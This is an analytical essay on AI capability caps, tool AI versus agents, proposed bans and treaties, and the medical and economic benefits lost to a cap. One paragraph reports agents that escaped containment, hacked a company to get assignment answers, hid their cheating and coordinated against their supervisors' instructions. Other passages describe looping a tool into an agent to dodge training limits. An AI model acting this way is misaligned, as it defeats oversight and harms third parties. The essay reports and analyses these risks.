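In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre locates the danger in AI that combines intelligence, generality and autonomy. Intelligence means performing at least as well as people, generality means doing so in many fields, and autonomy means pursuing goals without waiting for instructions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent, but it works in one field and runs only when a biologist gives it a sequence. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on roads. A chatbot with expert knowledge of everything is general, but a person decides what to do with its answers.

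Aguirre wants developers to build powerful "tool AI" that does not combine high levels of all three properties. According to the Keep the Future Human website, such tools would bring extraordinary benefits, and developers would have to give up only the systems that do combine them, until they can guarantee that those systems are secure. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, Aguirre said that existing AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". That describes chatbots better than the agents that companies now run.

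In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited job with limited time and resources. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic and another to plan how to make them, while its staff choose among the results. Drexler thinks such services could eventually cover practically every task, including developing new services. He therefore promises more or less all the benefits of superintelligence without any one system that carries its own goals from one job to the next.

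A complete set of Drexler's services would outperform people at nearly everything, though, which is more than most caps would allow, so he is proposing a safer way to build superhuman AI. Supporters of a strict cap would object most to the services that do AI research.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it develops theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how probable each answer to a question is. If a chemist asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the system might give a 30% chance, reflecting how much the plausible theories disagree. Its developers would train it to explain the world rather than to please users or complete tasks, so it should have less incentive to distort its answers.

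Bengio and colleagues hope a Scientist AI would speed up research, including research on AI safety. It could also guard against AI agents by blocking any proposed action it estimates is too likely to do harm. It could be very general and far more intelligent than any person, but it would lack autonomy, so people or other machines would have to run the experiments it suggested.

So neither Drexler nor Bengio is proposing narrow AI in the ordinary sense. A law that banned AI for being too capable would also ban the strongest versions of their designs.

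### What the proposals would leave legal

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped found, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. Scher and colleagues report that the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban would not apply to narrow tools. However, a Scientist AI that outperformed everybody at all intellectual work would probably count as superintelligence, even if it could never act.

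The November 2025 draft treaty from Scher and colleagues limits the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not go above 10²⁴.

Small narrow tools fit easily under these limits. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so a laboratory could train something similar without approval. But the limits apply to protein models as well as chatbots. ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above the 10²⁴ limit, so its developers would need an exception to train a successor on the same scale. Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, which would leave far more room for large scientific models.

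The treaty would affect narrow tools in other ways too. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, so some university groups would have to move their larger projects into them. The treaty would also restrict research into better training algorithms. Scher and colleagues want to target only work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, but a method that improves a chatbot often improves a biology model too.

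Sanders and Casar would limit AI based on what a system can do. The summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of overthrowing humanity. This ceiling is lower than Plan A's. The summary mentions no exemption for narrow systems, but the first part of the definition wouldn't cover AlphaFold, which lacks a broad range of abilities.

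The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these traits include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Even a very narrow system could have one of these traits. Read literally, the bill might ban a poker program because it deceives humans by bluffing. A model that designs viruses for gene therapy might also help someone design a biological weapon.

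So the bill could outlaw some medically useful tools that are far from general intelligence. Restricting a model that designs viruses may well be wise because people could misuse it, but a ban on superintelligence is an odd place to address that risk.

A broader criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, as Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would ban any system with at least one of six precursor traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can do both. Schlangen adds that nobody could possess, fund or deploy such a system, and that reckless as well as intentional violations could bring criminal penalties.

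Schlangen's reading of the wording looks right, though the sponsors may intend something milder. Under their summary, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, so companies might be able to keep modified versions of their models. But it is hard to see how they could remove a model's ability to do AI research without making it worse at programming in general.

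If the ban took away today's leading models, people would lose benefits they already have as well as future ones. The treaty from Scher and colleagues avoids this by leaving existing models in use. Such a ban would also be awkward for Casar, who said the bill would not pause all AI systems and was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reports. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objected that more capable AI could speed up medicine and scientific research and lower families' costs. This objection applies to almost any cap, and it doesn't address whether narrower systems could provide the same benefits.

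In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI. Banning only that would leave much more room for medical tools. But Reason reports that when an interviewer asked how the skinny bill would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill.

| Proposal | What it would ban | What would stay legal | When the ban could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Everything below that level | When scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it |
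| Draft treaty from Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Existing models and smaller training runs, some of them monitored | When developers can proceed safely, potentially after decades |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait | Systems with no listed trait, though the most advanced would face a pause | Never for superintelligence; the pause would end once new safety rules were in place |

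*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the proposed ban as permanent. People who think narrow tools could supply nearly everything worth having would expect to lose little from a permanent ban, but if they are wrong, it could forfeit most of the value of the future.

### Whether the useful part is also the dangerous part

Barnett disagrees with those who favour narrow tools. He expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general-purpose agents that could replace workers across many jobs. Medical progress depends on making and distributing treatments as well as discovering them, and on industries that have little to do with medicine. He argues that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners everywhere, because the scanners needed things like large plants for making liquid helium. He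 predicts that better medical AI alone would not be enough to cure cancer or reverse ageing either.

General agents could help with all this work, and Barnett says that is why people worry about them. He concludes that nobody can remove the danger without making the AI less useful.

The MRI example shows that medicine depends on the rest of the economy, but not that it depends on general AI, since people built the helium plants without any. Narrow tools could also help engineers and manufacturers. The benefits lost to a cap depend on how much slower progress would be with those tools than with general AI, and Barnett may be right that it would be a lot slower.

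His argument also concerns general agents, which need not be superhuman. Plan A would allow enormous numbers of them at about the level of the best human experts, and they could both design drugs and help build factories. His argument is therefore much stronger against the draft treaty or the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop AI earlier.

Usefulness and danger may not rise at the same rate, either. An AI that runs a factory has to plan and act, but it doesn't need to know how to design a virus or avoid being shut down. Other skills are much harder to separate. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for a thief. If danger rises steeply only when all three of Aguirre's properties are high, while usefulness rises gradually with each, then giving up some autonomy would remove a lot of risk with little loss of usefulness. But if most of the usefulness comes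 from autonomy, Barnett is right. Nobody has measured either relationship well enough to know which is the case.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to a person. The writer Gwern Branwen answered arguments of this kind in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), claiming that people will turn such tools into agents because agents perform better.

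Narrow tools could be much slower than a general agent if a person has to check each step. Suppose a research project has 1,000 steps and an AI needs one minute for each. An agent working alone could finish in about 17 hours. If a person spent an hour checking each step, checking alone would take 25 forty-hour weeks. That delay would be severe in software but would matter less in drug development, where clinical trials take years anyway. People could also check the work in batches, but they might then notice mistakes later.

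Branwen's other reason is that agents are better at thinking as well as acting. A system that can choose which data to examine, when to use outside software and how long to work on a problem should learn more than one that only receives what a person gives it, so removing its ability to act would also make its answers worse. This is a serious problem for Bengio's Scientist AI, which has to give excellent answers without acting, although it could still recommend which data its users should collect.

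Developments since 2016 have largely supported Branwen's argument. Companies that began with chatbots now sell agents, and Scher and colleagues point to programming as an area where AI has become better at pursuing goals over long tasks. But these companies were competing and free to build agents, and Branwen's argument shows only that tools will probably lose in an open market. Under a cap that applied to everyone, a company that kept to tools wouldn't risk losing customers to a rival's agent, as long as the rival obeyed the rules.

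Under a cap, the difference in performance would be part of the forgone benefit, and the larger it is, the more tempting it is to cheat. Cheating might also be easy. Someone could ask a question-answering system what to do next, have a short program carry out the answer, and repeat. That loop would turn a tool into an agent without any new training, so limits on training alone wouldn't prevent it.

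### Many tools working together

A drug company could also link separate tools that read papers, design molecules, order supplies and schedule experiments. If another program assigned the work and the whole system ran for weeks without supervision, the system might be both general and autonomous even though every part was narrow. Similarly, the specialists in a human company can together achieve things that none of them could alone.

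Drexler replies that connecting services doesn't give them a shared purpose. A translation tool won't start seeking power because someone links it to a chemistry tool. People can also inspect the messages between services and use separately trained services to check each other. This is reassuring if people really do inspect the messages, but thousands of tools could exchange more than anyone could read.

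A recent incident shows how badly supervision of a large group of AI agents can fail. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged in messages to each other that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The agents already had goals and could act by themselves, so the incident is weak evidence about whether protein models and translation tools would do anything similar.

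Most of the danger in a combined system probably lies in the program that plans and assigns the work. Regulators could miss this danger if they tested each tool separately, so they would have to examine the whole system as the company used it. They could require a person to assign the work instead of the program, but the company would then lose much of the speed it wanted from connecting the tools.

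## How soon superhuman AI could reduce deaths from disease

The baseline calculation assumes superhuman AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which nobody expects. The best-known optimistic forecast, Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicts that powerful AI would deliver in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human scientists would otherwise make in the next 50 to 100.

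Amodei defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can run experiments by directing people or laboratory robots. That is close to the highest capability Plan A allows, so if Amodei is right, much of the medical benefit may be possible within that limit. However, Plan A would not reach that level until the mid-2030s. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would rule out Amodei's virtual biologists altogether.

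### Where more intelligence helps

Amodei draws on economics to argue that more intelligence may help research little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Even a laboratory with a million geniuses would have to wait days for cells to grow. Good data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits are slow to change. He expects these limits to hold AI back at first and to loosen later, for instance if AI invents a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on live animals.

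Amodei thinks intelligence would speed up biology a great deal. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that they would come at least ten times as often. He is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

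The history of CRISPR suggests that AI might speed up discovery more than the development and approval of treatments. Scientists demonstrated the editing tool in 2012, and a regulator first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. A brilliant AI in the 1980s might have saved most of the 25 years before the discovery, but it is much less clear how many of the following 11 years it could have saved.

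### The dispute since 2024

Amodei has since made bolder claims. In September 2026 he commented on news that Anthropic's model Claude had found a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes, a discovery that Mion (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. He said that curing most diseases within 5 to 10 years sounded hard but might be possible if AI were used at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). In November he told investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?*

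The 2024 essay imagined these advances 7 to 12 years ahead if AI arrived quickly, which means 2036 at the latest, so the date has hardly moved. But its predictions were more modest. It said that some rare cancers might persist, that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and that heart disease would get better treatments.

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the new timeline impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, collects similar reactions from doctors and drug developers. Marcus is hostile to Amodei and chose which reactions to include, but some of the people he quotes are enthusiastic about AI. The medical researcher Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about what AI can do for health, also says that curing all these diseases in ten years is impossible. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company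 Eli Lilly, thinks it unlikely because much of biology remains unmapped and because randomized trials in people take longer than any other step.

### From an idea to a medicine

To make a new drug, researchers choose a target, usually a molecule in the body that contributes to a disease, and look for a compound that acts on it. They test the best candidate on animals, then on people in three phases of trials. The table's estimates of the time needed before human trials come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010). Its estimates of the durations and success rates of the later steps come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, and cover 2011 to 2020.

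| Step | Typical time | Share that succeed | What more intelligence could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a candidate, with animal tests | 5.5 years | Varies | Could shorten most of it, apart from the animal tests |
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% | Fewer toxic candidates |
| Phase 2, first good evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% | Better targets, so fewer failures |
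| Phase 3, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% | Stronger drugs, which need fewer patients |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | Faster paperwork |
| Manufacture and delivery | Months to decades | Varies | Better planning, cheaper production |

If AI made the first step instant, about 10.5 years would remain. A drug that took that long would need to enter trials by mid-2026 to reach patients within a decade of Amodei's video.

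Other estimates of how long drugs spend in human trials vary. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives seven years. According to one of the posts that Marcus reproduces, the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years from the first human test to approval, with a median of ten. Even seven years would leave little of Amodei's decade for discovering and distributing a drug.

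Failure may matter more than time. Multiplying the four success rates shows that only about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

The success rate is lowest in phase 2, often because the drug's target turns out not to matter much in people. If AI improved the understanding of disease enough to double that rate, the overall success rate would rise to about 16%, and the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although none would arrive sooner. According to Newsroom America, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, similarly wants to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage studies, and says AI is helping gradually.

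AI already saves time on paperwork. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives one example. Anthropic's founders have also told investors that its work can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports from months to minutes. These savings are useful but small, since taking six months off a 16-year process shortens it by about 3%.

### Whether better drugs need shorter trials

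Amodei gives a good reason to think the length of clinical trials isn't fixed. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking.

Statistics support Amodei's view that very effective drugs can be tested faster. Suppose half the patients with some cancer die within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers this to 45%, researchers need about 3,100 patients. If the drug lowers it to 10%, they need fewer than 50. Researchers can find 50 patients much faster than 3,100, and regulators also approve very effective drugs faster. Amodei thinks such a drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

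A small, short trial could plausibly be enough for a very effective drug that saves people who are about to die. That is harder to believe for a drug that healthy people would take for decades, because a large benefit doesn't make rare harms any easier to find. If none of 3,000 volunteers has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. Among a billion users, that could still mean nearly a million people. Some harms also take years to appear, whatever the size of the trial.

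AI might avoid some testing in people by predicting what a drug will do in the body. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, will reduce the number of attempts needed in people. But regulators would have good reason to check a simulator against ordinary trials before relying on it, which would take years for diseases that progress slowly. A drug developer quoted by Marcus says data exist for less than 1% of biology. If that is roughly right, AI would first need data from many new experiments.

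### COVID-19 vaccines, the fast case

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and researchers at the drug company Moderna and the US government designed a vaccine within about two days. The first volunteer received it nine weeks later, and US regulators authorised it for emergency use in December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months. It might have saved far more time in the preceding decades, when scientists were working out how to use mRNA, the genetic material in the vaccine, and how to stabilise the protein that the body makes from it.

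The rest of the process was fast for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped testing phases that they normally run one after another. The virus was also spreading so quickly that the trials soon had enough cases to give a result. In the Pfizer and BioNTech trial of more than 40,000 people, 170 volunteers fell ill within a few months, 162 of them in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group.

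Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. The large trials had not begun by then, so regulators would have had to rely on small studies or let researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such a policy might well have saved lives, but governments could adopt it without superhuman AI.

Drugs to prevent Alzheimer's are slow to test because the disease builds up in the brain for 15 years or more before symptoms appear. Researchers must either wait to see who falls ill or rely on a measurement, such as a blood test, that seems to predict it.

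### HIV treatment, the slow case

Approval doesn't get a drug to everyone who needs it. In 1996 doctors showed that combinations of three drugs could keep HIV under control, and the US death rate from the disease fell by nearly half the following year. But UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimates that deaths worldwide kept rising until 2004, when about two million people died. It took until 2016, 20 years after the breakthrough, for more than half of people with HIV to be receiving treatment. About nine million were still untreated in 2024.

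The delay had mostly financial and organisational causes, and ending it required no new scientific discovery. HIV treatment cost over $10,000 a year per patient in the late 1990s. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about $350, and international donors began paying for large programmes soon afterwards.

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. HIV treatment took two to four times as long to reach half the people who needed it. It is hard to deliver because clinics must keep supplying patients with drugs for life. A single-dose vaccine would be much easier to deliver, and Amodei expects AI to help with the logistics too. He is less confident about problems such as corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse treatment. Those problems may matter more to a patient in a poor country than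 whether AI discovers the cure in 2032 or 2037.

### Why curing cancer would add only about three years

Even a cure that reached everyone would raise life expectancy less than most people expect. Someone cured of cancer at 78 is still at an age when they can soon die of a stroke, pneumonia or a fall, which demographers call competing causes of death.

A simple model shows how much they matter. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. If doctors could halve that risk at every age, an 88-year-old would face the risk that an 80-year-old faces now, and people would die about eight years later on average. More generally, if cures remove a share s of the risk at every age:

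years gained ≈ 8 × log₂( 1 / (1 − s) )

The shares in the first two rows are rough figures for the United States.

| What medicine eliminates | Share of deaths | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 20% | 2.6 |
| Cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's and suicide | 47% | 7.3 |
| Nine-tenths of the risk from every cause | 90% | 27 |
| All but a hundredth of the risk | 99% | 53 |

The model assumes that each disease causes the same share of deaths at every age, which isn't true, but its result for cancer is close to published estimates. *In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) found that eliminating all cancer deaths in the United States would add about three years to life expectancy.

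Behind that average, the fifth of people who would have died of cancer gain about 13 years each, and everybody else gains nothing. Eliminating cancer would still be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine. But eliminating all four of Amodei's "relics" would add only about seven years to the average life, using suicide as a proxy for all deaths from mental illness.

Amodei also hopes to see the human lifespan double to 150, which in practice would require slowing ageing itself. In the model, medicine would have to cut the risk of dying about 360-fold at every age to move the typical age at death from 82 to 150 by curing diseases alone. Amodei calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that this rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood.

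### What slower ageing would be worth

If a treatment slowed ageing so that, from the age of 30, the risk of dying doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, the typical age at death would rise from about 82 to about 118, even with no other cures. Cancer, heart disease and dementia would all come later, so patients who survived one wouldn't immediately die of another. Bostrom's assumption of 1,400 more years is much stronger, since it requires the risk of dying to stop rising with age.

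*Substantial Health and Economic Returns from Delayed Aging* (Goldman and colleagues, 2013) estimated the value of a less dramatic advance by simulating the health of older Americans up to 2060. It found that delaying ageing would add 2.2 years to life expectancy, most of them healthy, and would be worth $7.1 trillion over 50 years. Progress against cancer or heart disease alone would bring smaller gains, mainly because people who avoided one disease would still die of others.

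Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) arrive at far larger values in *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging*, which estimates how much Americans would pay for longer and healthier lives, based on the value people place on reducing their risk of death. Slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and adding ten years $367 trillion, about 16 times US economic output in 2021. They also find that each improvement makes the next one more valuable, because extra years are worth more to people healthy enough to enjoy them.

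These amounts measure how much people value their lives, so nobody could tax or spend them. They also depend heavily on the method. For each year of life expectancy gained, Scott and colleagues' estimate is about 12 times as high as Goldman and colleagues'. The loss from a cap comes from receiving the benefit later. If people discount future benefits at 2% a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of a $367 trillion benefit by about $7 trillion. That figure leaves out most of the loss to people who would die during the year and miss the benefit entirely.

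Nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people. Amodei points out that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. These facts are decent evidence that ageing can be slowed in some animals, but weak evidence that anybody could slow it in humans within ten years.

Trials are an even bigger obstacle for ageing drugs than for Alzheimer's drugs, since directly testing whether a drug lengthens life could take decades. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that improves only if a person is ageing more slowly. Researchers could then learn in a year or two whether a drug worked. But to prove that a biomarker is reliable, they would have to give people treatments that improve it and see whether those people live longer. They could start that work now, without superhuman AI.

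### How a five-year cap delays a fifteen-year rollout

As in the baseline calculation, a cap delays cures even if they would have taken years to reach people anyway. Suppose superhuman AI arrives in 2030 and its cures spread steadily over 15 years, after which they prevent 30 million deaths a year that capped AI and ordinary medicine would not. A five-year cap would delay the start of this process until 2035.

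| Year | Deaths prevented that year without a cap | With a five-year cap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 10 million | 0 | 10 million |
| 2040 | 20 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2045 | 30 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| 2050 | 30 million | 30 million | 0 |

Over the whole period, the cap means 150 million deaths that the cures would otherwise have prevented:

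5 years × 30 million = 150 million

The total would be the same whether the cures took five years to spread or 40, because the cap delays the whole process by five years. A slower rollout only changes when the deaths occur. In this example, 25 million of the deaths occur while the cap is in force and the other 125 million after it ends, when few voters would connect them with the cap.

The exception is when something other than AI would have delayed the cures anyway. Suppose the AI needs two years to design good drugs, but hospitals can't test them in large numbers until 2038, whether or not there is a cap. The drugs would be ready in 2032 without the cap and in 2037 with it, but patients would receive them at the same time either way. If hospitals were ready by 2035, the cap would delay testing by two years, and the loss would be 60 million deaths instead of the 150 million from a full five-year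 delay.

Superhuman AI might reduce deaths from disease sooner even where trials, factories or clinics are the bottleneck, if it could ease the bottleneck too. It might design cheaper trials, build factories with robots or make countries rich enough to pay for more clinics. It could also make better use of limited trial capacity by choosing better drug candidates. If hospitals can test 1,000 drugs, raising the success rate from 8% to 16% would give them 160 medicines instead of 80. A cap on AI capability could therefore do harm even when trial capacity is full, unless capped AI could choose candidates nearly as well.

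People could also use the years of a cap to prepare for the cures by expanding trial networks, testing biomarkers and building clinics in poor countries. If this cut the rollout from 15 years to five, it would make up for the five-year delay. About as many people would die with a cap and a five-year rollout as with no cap and a 15-year rollout, with 225 million preventable deaths between 2030 and the end of the rollout in each case. But people could make the same preparations without a cap, which would save 150 million more lives if the launch went well.

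## What faster economic growth is worth against a risk of extinction

A cap could also keep people poorer than uncapped AI would make them. How much risk the extra income justifies depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) works this out for an imaginary planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone.

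### When to switch the AI off

Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption, meaning what each person spends on goods and services, by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Each year also carries a chance δ of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption then stays at its new level forever. The planner chooses T to maximise:

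e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c. The best choice is to keep the AI running until:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is initially worth about six years' consumption. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. Running the AI for longer is then worthwhile until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

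How soon they get there depends on gamma, which in this model measures how fast extra consumption loses value. (Bostrom's gamma of 0.26 was for extra years of life.) When gamma is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of income adds the same amount. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c/c₀), which reaches 10 when:

c/c₀ = e⁴ ≈ 55

At 10% growth, people become about 55 times richer in 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The planner accepts that risk in exchange for the gain.

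When gamma is 2, the wellbeing formula becomes 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner switches the AI off at that point, after four and a half years.

| Gamma | Consumption at switch-off | Years of running | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
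| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for a gamma of 1.5 isn't in Jones's paper, but it follows from the same rule. It matters because *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured gamma at around 1.5.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and the planner never turns the AI on at any of these gammas. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Since a reasonable person could believe either, the simple model can't be used to decide whether to run the AI, and is more useful for showing which assumptions matter.

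### Why unlimited income is worth so little

In Jones's second model, the planner decides once, either adopting the AI permanently and accepting a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopting it and keeping ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
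|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When gamma is 2, going from very fast growth to unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk of extinction by only about two percentage points, because wellbeing, 7 − 1/c, can never exceed 7 and an average American already has 6. If the alternative were no growth at all, unlimited income would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth would close much of the gap between 6 and 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

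The faster the economy could grow under a cap, the smaller the extinction risk worth accepting for uncapped growth. If capped AI gave 10% growth, unlimited income would justify only a 2.4% risk under Jones's formula. If the capped economy doubled every year, as supporters of Plan A expect, the figure would be about 0.4%.

If gamma is exactly 1, there is no ceiling on how good a life money can buy, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited income. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a higher gamma, as many economists do. But Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* mentions an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, that new products may raise the ceiling. A thousand years ago, nobody could buy antibiotics, however rich they were. If superhuman AI invented enough such products to double the ceiling from 7 to 14, the acceptable risk for unlimited income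 would rise from 7% to 54%. Nobody has good evidence about how high the ceiling would be with technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29% when gamma is 2. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of an extra year of life, because that year adds a full year of wellbeing instead of slightly improving a year that was already good. Jones writes that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units".

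Jones discounts future years by 1% a year, and people also face a 1% yearly risk of death, so an endless stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 of today's. If the death rate halves, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. That gain justifies an extinction risk of up to 25%, even if nobody gets any richer.

This is partly built into the model. Apart from discounting, Jones values a person's 150th year as much as their 50th, and someone who thinks long lives become stale would accept less risk. A larger problem is that the model's death rate never rises with age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real people's death rate rises steeply with age, so halving it adds only about eight years. With the same 1% discount rate, eight more years would justify an extinction risk of about 14% for someone with 40 years left. That is still well above what higher income justifies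 when gamma is 2, but the figures near 30% require a treatment for ageing.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on which benefits AI brings. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for unlimited income alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because with hardly any discounting, even a slightly lower death rate enormously increases the total future population and therefore total wellbeing.

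The 91% figure applies only to a choice between AI now and AI never, so it is a weaker argument against a cap than it sounds. Under the same assumptions, launching a year later would be better if the wait reduced the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. During that year, half a percent of people would die of causes the AI would have prevented, but almost all the other benefits would still be available afterward.

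### Growth that continues without the AI

In Jones's simple model, growth stops when the AI is turned off, which overstates the AI's benefit. Houlden corrects this by letting the economy grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off. He also spreads the extinction risk over time. With gamma close to 1, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. If gamma is 2 or 3, the planner never turns it on.

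Houlden then considers a six-month pause that would reduce the AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming the AI brings 30% growth. The pause helps only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in the cases where it doesn't help, it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

A cautious planner with a high gamma would gain less from a pause because, at gamma 2, they would run this AI for only about five years in any case. Cutting a tenth off the yearly risk would therefore lower the total risk by only about half a percentage point. The pause would also have to deliver that safety improvement, and Houlden assumes it would without modelling how.

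He also looked for the best length of pause, and at first found that under many assumptions it was best not to pause at all. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had sometimes returned a good answer instead of the best one. In the corrected results, pausing is best in more cases, so the original table is not reliable evidence against it.

### When waiting reveals the danger

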